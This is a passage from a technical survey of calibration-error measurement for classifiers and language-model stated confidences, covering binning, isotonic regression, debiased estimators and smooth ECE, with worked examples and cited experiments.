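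The choice of bins can change the size of the gap between two recalibration methods without changing their ranking. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares recalibration methods for a decision model called Laya under five binning rules. Temperature scaling beat isotonic regression under all five, by 0.035 with ten equal-width bins and by 0.014 with ten equal-mass bins.

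Roelofs and colleagues justify assuming a rising curve by arguing that a model trained to maximise likelihood should, given unlimited data, have an ROC curve that bends only one way. (An ROC curve plots the share of right answers above each confidence threshold against the share of wrong ones.) That shape implies that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. The argument suits an image classifier, whose training directly rewards a high probability for the correct label. It does not cover a language model's stated confidence, which is generated text and may never have been trained to reflect whether the answer is correct. Stated confidence could plausibly violate the assumption on questions about popular misconceptions, if the model gives its highest confidence to widely repeated wrong answers.

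A flat curve satisfies the assumption, but the sweep can still underestimate its calibration error. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A clearer example is a hypothetical model that spreads its confidences evenly from 0.5 to 1 and is right 75 per cent of the time at every level, which gives a true error of 0.125. With two bins, chance decides which has the higher accuracy, so about half of all tests fail the first check. In those tests, the sweep falls back on a single bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both about 0.75, and reports an error near 0.

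*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* uses the sweep for all its calibration figures on 30 open-weight language models and finds that instruction tuning makes calibration worse. If tuning also flattens the curve, the sweep would tend to use fewer bins for the tuned models, which would make the deterioration look smaller than it is.

### Isotonic regression

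Isotonic regression also relies on a rising curve, but it determines both the number of bins and their edges from the data. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan propose it as a replacement for fixed bins in reliability diagrams in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020). Their motivating example is a set of 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, for which 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins produced drastically different diagrams.

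The calculation uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. It starts with a separate group for each distinct confidence. If a group has a higher accuracy than the next one up, the algorithm merges the two, and it repeats this until accuracy never falls as confidence rises. If three groups of 20 answers have accuracies of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80, the first two become one group of 40 with an accuracy of 0.65. The final groups are the bins. For one of the Niamey forecasting systems, the algorithm merged all forecasts from 9/52 to 20/52 into one bin, for which it rained 12.5 per cent of the time, and all those from 21/52 to 42/52 into another, for which it rained 48.1 per cent of the time.

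Dimitriadis and colleagues simulated calibrated forecasts with several confidence distributions and compared how accurately each method recovered the calibration curve. At every sample size, isotonic regression had a smaller mean squared error than 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins and than equal-mass bins whose number grew with the sample. They measure miscalibration as the drop in the Brier score when the fitted values replace the original confidences. Because the measure compares each confidence with the fitted curve, it would detect the error in the flat example above even if isotonic regression merged every answer into one group.

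Like binned ECE, the measure can never be negative, so sampling noise makes it positive on average even when the model is perfectly calibrated. If the true calibration curve falls over some range of confidence, the algorithm flattens it there, and the measure will be too low on a large test.

### Rounded confidences

All of these methods work most naturally when every answer has a different confidence, and the theory in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* assumes this. But many answers share the same stated confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models for a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100 on three question sets. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and the three most common values made up 78 to 92 per cent of each model's responses.

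Round-number confidences often fall exactly on the edge of an equal-width bin, so their grouping depends on the evaluator's rule for edges. LLaMA-4-Maverick's most common response, for example, was 90%. With ten bins, those answers go either with the ones in the 80s or with the ones at 95% and 100%, depending on the rule. With 15 bins, an edge at 93.3% separates 90% from 95%.

Equal-mass bins have to split answers that have the same confidence. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 in 42 per cent of cases, so at least three of ten equal-mass bins would contain nothing else. The bin each of these answers goes into then depends on how the software orders ties. Suppose 100 answers all have a confidence of 0.9 and 90 of them are right, so the calibration error is 0. If two equal-mass bins each get five of the wrong answers, the binned ECE is also 0. If one bin gets all ten, the accuracies are 1.0 and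 0.8, and the binned ECE is 0.10. This could happen if the test file lists easy questions first and the sort preserves that order.

Published methods handle tied confidences differently. The code for *AssertBench* sorts the confidences and cuts the list every 50 answers, even where that splits a tie. *Calibration without Ground Truth* makes groups whose sizes differ by at most one, which also splits ties. The recalibration method in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) includes a tie-breaking parameter. Breaking ties at random prevents the order of the questions from distorting the result, but the extra bins created by splitting ties still add noise without separating any confidence levels.

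Ties in confidence also disrupt the sweep. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68 per cent of cases. With three equal-mass bins, the top two would contain only these cases, and whether their accuracies were in the right order would depend on chance.

Dai and Wang compared the two binning schemes for two models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using ten bins and two confidence scales:

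| Model | Scale | Equal-width | Equal-mass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 | 0.031 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.007 |

On the 0–100 scale, the binning scheme alone changes the reported error by about a third. On the 0–20 scale, the difference is below 0.01, which Dai and Wang attribute to confidences being spread more evenly across the bins. The true errors are unknown, so the lower equal-mass figures are not necessarily more accurate.

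The paper's numbers also warrant caution. It gives GPT-5.2's equal-width error on MMLU as 0.082 in one table and 0.07 in another. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it reports an average AUROC of 0.79, meaning that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one 79 per cent of the time, with ties counted as half. But the AUROC could be at most about 0.64 on each of the three question sets, given how often the paper says the model gave a confidence of 100 and how often those answers were right.

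When a model uses only a few values, the evaluator can avoid the choice between schemes by giving each distinct value its own bin. If $n_v$ answers have confidence $v$ and a share $\mathrm{acc}_v$ of them are right, the estimate is

$$\sum_v \frac{n_v}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_v - v\big|.$$

This removes discretisation bias because all answers in a bin share one true gap, so gaps of opposite sign cannot cancel. With unlimited questions, the estimate therefore equals the true calibration error, whatever the shape of the calibration curve. It also requires no tie-breaking or choice of bin edges. If accuracy never falls as the stated value rises, the squared version of this estimate equals the isotonic measure of Dimitriadis and colleagues.

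Noise bias remains, and it is worst for rare values. GPT-5.2 used 21 distinct values, and 18 of them together made up about 15 per cent of its answers. On a 1,000-question test, that is an average of about eight answers per rare value. Merging neighboring rare values into one bin reduces the noise, and any cancellation this causes affects only that 15 per cent. The common values have enough answers for each to have its own bin, and their accuracy estimates become precise relatively quickly. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, the error in the estimated curve shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ when confidences take a fixed set of values, but only to $n^{-1/3}$ when they are continuous. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many questions with fixed values and eight times as many with continuous ones.

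## Debiased estimators

Changing the bins can reduce noise bias but not remove it. A debiased estimator calculates the amount that chance adds to each bin's squared gap and subtracts it. Corrections for the absolute gap are rougher.

### The correction

Let $a_b$ be the true accuracy of bin $b$, meaning the share of correct answers among all answers in the population that fall in that bin. Assume for now that every answer in the bin has the same confidence, $\mathrm{conf}_b$. Over repeated tests with $n_b$ answers in the bin, the observed accuracy averages $a_b$ and has variance $a_b(1-a_b)/n_b$. The expected squared gap is therefore

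$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b)^2\big] = (a_b - \mathrm{conf}_b)^2 + \frac{a_b(1-a_b)}{n_b}.$$

The evaluator wants the first term on the right, and the second is noise. She does not know $a_b$, so she has to estimate the noise from the observed accuracy. Putting $\mathrm{acc}_b$ in place of $a_b$ gives a value that is slightly too small on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{acc}_b(1-\mathrm{acc}_b)\big] = \frac{n_b-1}{n_b}\,a_b(1-a_b).$$

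Dividing by $n_b - 1$ instead of $n_b$ makes up the difference exactly. The debiased estimate of squared calibration error is then

$$\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\left[(\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b)^2-\frac{\mathrm{acc}_b(1-\mathrm{acc}_b)}{n_b-1}\right].$$

Statisticians call the version without the subtraction the plug-in estimator. In the worked example, with 100 answers in five bins, its value was 0.002. The observed accuracies were 0.50, 0.70, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, so $\mathrm{acc}_b(1-\mathrm{acc}_b)$ averages 0.1755. Dividing by 19 gives a correction of about 0.0092, so the debiased estimate is about −0.0072.

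The correction comes from weather forecasting. Meteorologists split the Brier score into reliability (their name for squared calibration error), resolution (how much accuracy varies between bins) and uncertainty (overall accuracy times one minus overall accuracy). The score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, which in the worked example is 0.002 − 0.0216 + 0.1971 = 0.1775. Ferro and Fricker (2012) showed in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* that the standard calculation overestimates reliability, and they proposed a replacement with smaller biases. Bröcker (2012) warned in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* that the standard calculation is also too optimistic about the score a forecaster could reach by recalibrating. In the worked example, recalibration could lower the Brier score from 0.1775 to 0.1755 according to the uncorrected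 figures, but the corrected estimate of the attainable score is 0.1847, so no improvement is expected.

The correction can matter even on a long test. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, applied it to more than 3,000 daily forecasts for Dresden, made over ten years. Each gave the probability that the next day would be more than 5°C warmer than the seasonal norm. With ten equal-width bins, the correction reduced the squared calibration error from 0.00091 to 0.00041, which suggests that more than half of the apparent miscalibration was noise.

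### Negative estimates, clipping and square roots

An unbiased estimate of a squared error can be negative, even though the error itself cannot. If the true error is 0 and the estimate varies from test to test, the estimate must fall below 0 on some tests to average 0.

The estimate of −0.0072 means that the observed gaps were smaller than chance usually makes them. A perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would have an average plug-in value of 0.0084, compared with 0.002 in the example. Its debiased estimate would average 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.006, so −0.0072 is unremarkable and does not indicate unusually good calibration. A model with a small true error could also produce it.

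Many evaluators clip negative estimates to 0. Clipping never moves a single estimate further from the truth, but it raises the average because it changes only the negative values. For the perfectly calibrated model just described, the clipped estimate averages about 0.002, which restores roughly a quarter of the noise bias. This bias matters most when averaging many small estimates, such as one for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. It is better to average the unclipped values and clip only the final result, if at all.

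Siegert suggests scaling back the whole correction until each part of the Brier score is in its permitted range. In the worked example, this applies only 22 per cent of the correction. The calibration error becomes 0, as with clipping, but resolution and uncertainty change too, so the three parts still add up to the Brier score.

Taking the square root to get an RMS error reintroduces bias in two ways. A negative estimate has no real square root, so the evaluator has to clip it to 0 first. On 100 questions, the calibrated model above would then have an average RMS error of about 0.03 instead of 0, though this is well below the plug-in average of about 0.09. For a clearly miscalibrated model, the RMS estimate is too low on average, because the square root compresses high values more than low ones. Suppose the true squared error is 0.010 and two tests give 0.004 and 0.016. These average to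 the correct value, but their square roots, 0.063 and 0.126, average 0.095 instead of 0.100. Publishing the unclipped squared estimate next to the RMS figure avoids both problems.

### The same estimator as an average over pairs

The derivation above assumed that all answers in a bin have the same confidence. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, use a form that does not need this assumption. Write $D_i = Y_i - C_i$ for the error of answer $i$. Squaring the average error in a bin multiplies every error by every other error and also by itself:

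$$\Big(\frac{1}{n_b}\sum_i D_i\Big)^2=\frac{1}{n_b^2}\Big[\sum_i D_i^2+\sum_{i\neq j}D_iD_j\Big].$$

Noise bias comes from the terms $D_i^2$, which are never negative, even when the model is perfectly calibrated. The product of two different errors has no such bias. The answers are independent, so the product averages the square of the bin's true gap. The estimator therefore drops the terms $D_i^2$ and averages the rest:

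$$\frac{1}{n_b(n_b-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}D_iD_j.$$

In a bin with three answers at 0.8 confidence, two right and one wrong, the errors are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8. The products of the three pairs are 0.04, −0.16 and −0.16, which average −0.093. The earlier formula gives the same result by subtracting the correction, 0.111, from the squared gap, 0.018.

The two forms give the same result when all confidences in a bin are equal. When confidences vary, the pair form is still correct for the bin's average gap, while the earlier formula leaves out the spread in confidence. The difference is usually negligible in narrow bins.

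A bin needs at least two answers because a single answer has no partner in the pair form and makes the earlier formula divide by zero. For this reason, *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020), a paper on medical predictions, restricts its debiased estimator to bins with two or more cases. Sun and colleagues drop single-answer bins, which lowers the estimate if those bins are miscalibrated. Siegert gives a version of Ferro and Fricker's formula that keeps the uncorrected squared gap for these bins, so their noise remains in the estimate.

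The effect is small unless a bin is very sparse. If a bin has probability $w_b$, dropping it when it holds only one answer multiplies its expected contribution by $1-(1-w_b)^{n-1}$. A bin that receives 2 out of 500 answers on average loses about 14 per cent of its contribution, while one that receives 50 loses practically nothing. If each stated confidence has its own bin, rare values can easily cause this loss, which is another reason to merge them with their neighbors.

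Either treatment leaves some bias in the estimate for a miscalibrated model, and Ferro and Fricker prove that no unbiased decomposition of the Brier score exists. But for a perfectly calibrated model, the version by Sun and colleagues has an expected value of exactly 0, because every bin it drops has a true gap of 0.

### How many questions the correction saves

Kumar and colleagues prove that debiasing reduces the number of questions needed. They consider a model that gives only $B$ distinct confidences, each with its own bin, and has a squared calibration error of $\mathcal{E}^2$. They ask how large a test must be for the estimate to lie between half and one and a half times $\mathcal{E}^2$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The following sizes are enough, where $c$ is a constant that may differ between the two:

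$$n \ge c\,\frac{B}{\mathcal{E}^2}\log\frac{B}{\delta}\quad\text{(plug-in)},\qquad n \ge c\,\frac{\sqrt{B}}{\mathcal{E}^2}\log\frac{B}{\delta}\quad\text{(debiased)}.$$

Ignoring the logarithmic factor, going from 25 bins to 100 quadruples the number of test questions needed for the plug-in estimator but only doubles it for the debiased one. Halving the RMS calibration error to be measured quadruples the number for both. The theorems do not give the value of $c$, so an evaluator can use them to see how the number of questions grows but not to calculate how many are needed.

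The debiased estimator needs fewer test questions because errors in different bins partly cancel. The noise in the plug-in estimate grows with $B/n$ because every bin adds a positive amount. After the correction, each bin still has an error of order $1/n$, but this error has mean 0, so it is positive in some bins and negative in others. These errors are independent, so their sum is only about $\sqrt{B}/n$.

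For a perfectly calibrated model with uniform confidences, 1,000 questions and 15 equal bins, the plug-in estimate averages 0.0025. The debiased estimate averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.001. With 100 bins, the plug-in average rises to about 0.017, and the standard deviation of the debiased estimate rises to only about 0.0026.

The proof requires balanced bins, meaning that each has a probability of at least $1/(2B)$, half an equal share. With ten bins, each must receive at least 5 per cent of all answers in the population. Equal-width bins often fail this condition. In the earlier example with 500 answers, the bin from 0.3 to 0.4 received 0.4 per cent. Kumar and colleagues show that equal-mass bins very probably meet the condition if the evaluator sets their edges on a separate sample whose size is at least a constant times $B\log(B/\delta)$.

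The advantage is largest when the true error is small compared with the noise. As the test grows and the true error stays fixed, the estimators' remaining error comes mainly from random variation in the miscalibrated bins, which shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for both. Siegert simulated such a case using 250 forecasts with six distinct values, one of them badly overconfident, for a true squared error of 0.034. Over 100 trials, the correction changed the average bias from +0.0032 to −0.0012, which is close enough to 0 to be chance. But the estimates varied by about 0.012 from trial to trial, so their mean squared error fell by only 5 per cent.

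### A test on CIFAR-10

Kumar and colleagues compared the two estimators on a VGG16 image classifier, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used 3,000 images to recalibrate the model and round its outputs to a fixed set of values. They did this separately for each of the ten classes, with 10 or 100 values per class. They measured the calibration of all ten class probabilities instead of only the highest one.

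The researchers used the other 7,000 images as an artificial population, so they could calculate its squared calibration error directly. They drew samples of various sizes from it with replacement, applied both estimators and recorded each estimate's squared distance from the known value. They repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size.

The debiased estimates were closer to the known value on average, especially with small samples or 100 bins. With 10 bins, the researchers say that the distribution of errors did not show which estimator was better overall, although the debiased one avoided very bad estimates. This fits the theory, since 10 bins produce much less noise bias than 100. Evaluators of language models usually use 10 or 15 bins, so they should expect a smaller gain than the 100-bin results suggest.

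In another experiment on the same dataset, the researchers used the estimators to choose among rounded versions of a classifier. They picked the version with the lowest Brier score among those whose upper confidence bound on calibration error was below 0.015. They could use 100 bins per class with the debiased estimator but only 15 with the plug-in estimator, because noise inflated its estimates more. The version chosen with the plug-in estimator had a 13 per cent higher Brier score.

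### Discretisation bias remains

Debiasing removes noise from the estimate of the binned error, but it cannot recover miscalibration that cancels inside a bin. The CIFAR-10 test could not show this limitation because the researchers had already rounded the model's outputs to one value per bin. With continuous confidences, the estimate approaches the binned error, which can be lower than the true error.

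The loss may be small. The earlier model, whose confidences are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 and which is right 75 per cent of the time at every level, has a true squared calibration error of 0.0208. With five bins of width 0.1, a debiased estimate averages about 0.0200, and adding questions does not close the gap.

Using more bins reduces discretisation bias, and debiasing makes it possible to do so with less added error. For a calibration curve without sudden jumps (the Lipschitz condition from the discussion of bin numbers), Sun and colleagues show that the discretisation bias in the squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/B^2$. The variance of the estimate has one part that grows with $B/n^2$ and another, of order $1/n$, that does not depend on $B$. Balancing bias against variance gives a number of bins proportional to $n^{2/5}$, compared with $n^{1/3}$ in the bound for ordinary binned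 ECE. As a rough guide, a multiplier of 1 gives about 16 bins instead of 10 for 1,000 questions, and 40 instead of 22 for 10,000.

### Debiasing the absolute error

Most published ECE figures use absolute gaps, for which no unbiased estimator exists. Kumar and colleagues propose an approximate correction based on simulation:

1. Compute the ordinary binned ECE.
2. For each bin, draw a simulated accuracy from a normal distribution with mean $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and variance $\mathrm{acc}_b(1-\mathrm{acc}_b)/n_b$.
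3. Compute the binned ECE again with the simulated accuracies, and average the result over many repetitions.
4. Treat the increase over the ordinary ECE as the noise bias, and subtract it from the ordinary ECE.

In the worked example, the ordinary ECE is 0.040 and the simulated values average 0.080. The estimated bias is therefore 0.040, and the corrected ECE is almost exactly 0.

The researchers tested the method by resampling, as before, but on the top prediction of recalibrated VGG16 models. For ImageNet, they used 3,000 images for recalibration and 47,000 as the population, with 15 or 100 equal-mass bins. The corrected estimates were much closer to the population's binned ECE than the ordinary estimates were, particularly with small samples or many bins. The result was the same on CIFAR-10. The researchers call the method a heuristic and leave open whether it has a provable guarantee.

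The correction is too small for a perfectly calibrated model. The observed gaps already contain one round of sampling noise, and the simulation adds a second round of the same size. The simulated gaps therefore have a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of the observed ones. If $v$ is the null value of ordinary binned ECE, the simulated ECE averages about $\sqrt{2}\,v$, and the corrected estimate averages

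$$v-(\sqrt{2}\,v-v)=(2-\sqrt{2})\,v\approx 0.59\,v.$$

The method leaves about 59 per cent of the noise bias in place. With 1,000 questions, 15 bins and uniform confidences, it lowers the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model from 0.038 to about 0.022.

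## Smooth ECE

The methods described so far all estimate true calibration error or its binned version. A tiny change in a model's confidences can move true calibration error from 0 to almost 0.5, and a larger test cannot fix this. Smooth ECE replaces bins with a weighted average over nearby confidences, so a small change in the confidences causes only a small change in the score.

### The discontinuity

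A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose its confidence is 0.501 on the right answers and 0.499 on the wrong ones. The true calibration error is then 0.499, because the success rate is 1 at the first level and 0 at the second. An even number of equal-width bins puts an edge at 0.5, which separates the two groups and gives a binned ECE of 0.499, but an odd number puts both groups in the middle bin and gives about 0. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives this example.

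*How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen et al., 2024) shows when such jumps are possible. In a finite set of questions, they require at least two questions with the same confidence, which is common for stated confidences. In a continuous population, they can occur even without repeated values. Jumps are impossible only if the calibration error equals the average distance between the model's confidence on each question and its chance of getting that question right.

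Few models meet this condition. If a model always gives the same answer to a given question, its chance of being right on that question is 0 or 1. If such a model is calibrated and always reports 0.8, its calibration error is 0, but its confidence differs from its chance of being right by 0.32 on average. Tiny changes to its confidence that separate right answers from wrong ones would raise its calibration error to about 0.32. Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that an arbitrarily small change can make the error jump up but not down.

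### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues propose a different target: how far a model's confidences would have to move for the model to become perfectly calibrated. If $g$ stands for any perfectly calibrated assignment of confidences to the same questions, the distance from calibration is the smallest possible value of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|C - g|\,\big].$$

In the example above, moving every confidence back to 0.5 changes the confidences by 0.001 on average, so the distance is at most 0.001. The distance never exceeds true calibration error, because replacing each confidence $C$ with $c(C)$ produces a calibrated model, and the average change is the calibration error.

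The distance is hard to measure. It depends on the questions themselves, because the nearest calibrated model may treat two questions differently even if the original model gave them the same confidence. An evaluator who has only the pairs $(C, Y)$ can narrow the distance to a range, and Błasiok and colleagues show that its lower end can be as low as about the square of its upper end. According to *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026), finding the exact distance is NP-hard in general even with full information, which means that no efficient algorithm is known or expected.

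Evaluators therefore need a substitute that rises and falls with the distance. Błasiok and colleagues call a measure $\mu$ consistent if there are positive constants such that

$$k_1\, d^{\,s} \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; k_2\, d^{\,r},$$

where $d$ is the distance from calibration. (This is unrelated to statistical consistency, which means that an estimate approaches the right value as the sample grows.) The upper bound ensures that a nearly calibrated model gets a low score, and the lower bound ensures that a badly calibrated one does not. Because of the square in the range above, $s$ must be at least twice $r$ for any measure computed from the pairs alone.

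True calibration error, binned ECE and the Brier score all fail this test. True calibration error can be 0.499 for a model only 0.001 from calibration. Binned ECE can be 0 for a model far from calibration. The Brier score is 0.25 for a calibrated model that always predicts 0.5. Binned ECE plus the width of the widest bin is an upper bound on the distance, but a loose one. With ten equal-width bins, a binned ECE of 0.04 shows only that the distance is at most 0.14, even before allowing for sampling noise.

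Several measures do pass, including one based on pairs of answers, which the next section covers. Another is the smooth calibration error of Kakade and Foster (2008), which is easily confused with smooth ECE. It is the largest weighted average error possible when the weights vary gently with confidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that another measure, which smooths the outcomes with a fixed bandwidth of 0.01, is also called smooth ECE.

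### The algorithm

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, wanted a consistent measure that an evaluator could also read off a reliability diagram. At a given bandwidth $\sigma$, the calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the residual $Y_i - C_i$ for each answer.
2. Spread each residual over nearby confidences with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve of standard deviation $\sigma$ centred on $C_i$.
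3. Average these curves over all answers.
4. Integrate the absolute value of the average curve from 0 to 1.

In symbols, with $K_\sigma$ for the Gaussian kernel, the result is

$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n K_\sigma(t, C_i)\,(Y_i - C_i)\Big|\,dt.$$

A Gaussian centred at 0.95 would extend past 1, the maximum confidence. The kernel reflects any part that extends below 0 or above 1 back into the range, so each residual keeps its full weight.

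The worked example with 100 answers had 20 answers at each of five confidence levels. If all answers in a bin have its mean confidence, the residuals contribute −0.01 at 0.55, +0.01 at 0.65, −0.01 at 0.75, −0.01 at 0.85 and 0 at 0.95. With a bandwidth of 0.05, each contribution spreads into its neighbours and partly cancels with those of opposite sign. The smoothed curve is negative below 0.6, positive from 0.6 to 0.7 and negative above 0.7:

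| Confidence | Signed area under the curve | Absolute area |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | −0.0068 | 0.0068 |
| 0.6–0.7 | +0.0037 | 0.0037 |
| above 0.7 | −0.0168 | 0.0168 |
| Total | −0.020 | 0.027 |

The smoothed error at this bandwidth is 0.027. With a bandwidth close to 0, nothing would cancel and the error would be 0.04, the same as the binned ECE. With a very large bandwidth, it would fall to 0.02, the difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy.

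### Choosing the bandwidth

Smooth ECE is the smoothed error at the bandwidth where the two are equal:

$$\mathrm{smECE}_{\sigma^*} = \sigma^*.$$

There is exactly one such bandwidth. Smoothing with a wide Gaussian gives the same curve as smoothing with a narrower one and then smoothing the result again. The second smoothing can cancel positive parts of the curve against negative ones, but it cannot increase the total absolute area. The smoothed error therefore never rises as $\sigma$ grows, so it equals $\sigma$ exactly once.

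This argument holds only if the evaluator smooths the residuals. If the evaluator instead smoothed the outcomes and compared them with the diagonal, a calibrated model that always reports 0.5 would get an error of about $0.8\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the bandwidth.

Bisection finds the bandwidth that equals its own smoothed error. It starts with the range from 0 to 1 and computes the smoothed error using the midpoint as the bandwidth. If the error is below the bandwidth, the answer lies in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half. Ten rounds narrow the range to about 0.001. In the worked example, a bandwidth of 0.05 is too large because it gives an error of 0.027, and 0.025 is too small because it gives 0.038. The error equals the bandwidth at about 0.034, which is the smooth ECE.

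### Guarantees and sample size

Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that, for the whole population of questions,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d \;\le\; \mathrm{smECE} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{d}.$$

Here $d$ is the lowest distance from calibration compatible with the pairs $(C, Y)$. A smooth ECE of 0.05 implies that $d$ is between about 0.0006 and 0.10. Kakade and Foster's smooth calibration error is a closer measure of $d$, always within a factor of two of it. But no measure based on the pairs alone can always be that close to the true distance, because the pairs do not determine it. Smooth ECE never exceeds true calibration error, and it is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

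On a finite test, they prove that the smoothed error is within $\varepsilon$ of its population value, for all bandwidths of at least $\sigma_0$ at once, with probability at least 2/3 if

$$n \ge \frac{k}{\sigma_0\,\varepsilon^2}$$

for some constant $k$. Halving the margin $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many questions. If the evaluator wants the same relative precision for a model with half the error, both $\sigma_0$ and $\varepsilon$ halve, and the test must be eight times as long. The theorem does not give $k$, so it cannot set the size of an actual test.

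Smooth ECE also has a null value above 0 on a finite test, since chance residuals do not cancel completely. The method used earlier for binned ECE gives an approximation. For a calibrated model with confidences spread uniformly from 0 to 1, the smoothed noise averages about $0.166/\sqrt{n\sigma}$. Setting this equal to $\sigma$ gives a null value of about $0.30\,n^{-1/3}$:

| Questions | Smooth ECE | Binned ECE, 10 bins | Binned ECE, 15 bins |
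|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.052 | 0.070 | 0.086 |
| 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.012 |

Smooth ECE is less noisy than binned ECE on short tests because a larger error leads to a wider bandwidth. On long tests its bandwidth shrinks, and binned ECE with a fixed number of bins has the lower null value. For the worked example, a similar calculation with its five confidence levels gives a null value of about 0.05, so the measured smooth ECE of 0.034 is no more evidence of miscalibration than the binned ECE of 0.04 was.

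### Experiments and the smoothed diagram

Błasiok and Nakkiran tried the method on four datasets: an image classifier's predictions on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, solar flare forecasts for 731 days, rain forecasts for 346 days in the Finnish city of Tampere, and 1,000 synthetic predictions whose true curve rises and falls. They compared their diagrams with binned ones, choosing the number of bins by cross-validation. These examples show how the diagrams look but do not establish which score is closer to the truth.

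A separate demonstration tested the discontinuity of binned ECE. It started with nearly calibrated predictions, then raised those for positive cases and lowered those for negative cases by at most 0.05. Binned ECE with 20 bins rose from 0.06 to 0.31, while smooth ECE stayed nearly constant.

The smoothed reliability diagram plots a weighted average of the outcomes near each confidence, with weights from the same Gaussian kernel. The thickness of the line shows how many answers have confidences nearby, which a standard binned diagram leaves out. The average distance between the line and the diagonal, weighted by thickness, approximates smooth ECE. It can be off by up to 0.8 times the bandwidth, so for a smooth ECE of 0.05 this average could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.09. Błasiok and Nakkiran accept this error because the alternative, plotting the smoothed residuals added back to the confidences,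 could give values below 0 or above 1.

*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) criticizes the diagram for not showing sharpness, a measure of how informative the confidences are. The paper reports that this made it much harder to compare histogram binning with isotonic regression.

### A different quantity

Smooth ECE does not estimate true calibration error, even on an unlimited test. Suppose a model has confidence 0.51 on its right answers and 0.49 on its wrong ones, with equal numbers of each. Its true calibration error is 0.49, its distance from calibration is at most 0.01, and its smooth ECE is about 0.062. A smooth ECE from one paper is therefore not comparable with a binned ECE from another.

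Smoothing can also hide errors that matter in practice. For example, a model might give 90% confidence on half its answers and get 95% of them right, then give 95% confidence on the other half and get 90% right. Its true calibration error is 0.05, but smooth ECE is about 0.030 because the opposite residuals partly cancel. A user who accepts only answers at 95% confidence would get twice as many wrong answers as expected.

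Błasiok and colleagues argue that the distance from calibration is the better target for models with continuous confidences. A neural network is likely to give every input a different confidence, so true calibration error may greatly overstate how far it is from calibration. In the 90/95 example, changing every confidence by only 0.025, to 0.925, would make the model perfectly calibrated. For models that use a few fixed values, Błasiok and Nakkiran consider it reasonable to give each value its own bin, as with the Tampere forecasts, which are all multiples of 10 per cent. Separate bins would show the full error of 0.05 in the 90/95 example, so they suit most stated confidences better than smooth ECE does.

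### Logit-smoothed ECE

Chidambaram and colleagues remove the discontinuity in another way. They convert each confidence to its logit, $\ln\big(C/(1-C)\big)$, add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and convert the result back to a confidence. They then compute the calibration error of the noisy confidences. Because a logit can be any real number, the noisy confidences stay between 0 and 1 without reflection.

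The evaluator has to choose $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ shrinks to 0 more slowly than $1/n$ as the number of questions $n$ grows, the estimate converges to the true calibration error, provided that the logits of right and wrong answers each have a density that is continuous almost everywhere. This is consistent with the earlier result that some curves are undetectable at any given test size, because the theorem does not specify how many questions are needed to detect a particular curve.

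The researchers used the measure to check whether the discontinuity affects real models. On 1,000 samples from a version of the 0.5 example, binned ECE jumped between about 0 and 0.5 as the number of bins went from 1 to 100, while logit-smoothed ECE stayed near 0 except with very large noise. For three pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, however, binned ECE hardly changed with the number of bins, logit-smoothed ECE tracked it closely, and the same network was best calibrated by both measures. For a range of pretrained ImageNet models, binned, logit-smoothed and smooth ECE were nearly identical.

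This is good evidence that the discontinuity matters little for image classifiers on tests of 10,000 images or more, although the researchers say that their evaluation is far from comprehensive. Kumar and colleagues found that finer bins at least doubled the measured error on ImageNet, but they had recalibrated their model first, which tends to leave small errors of both signs that cancel inside wide bins.

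The result may not hold for stated confidences, because a change of 0.001 could move all the answers at a round number, such as 90%, into the bin below.

### Truthful calibration measures

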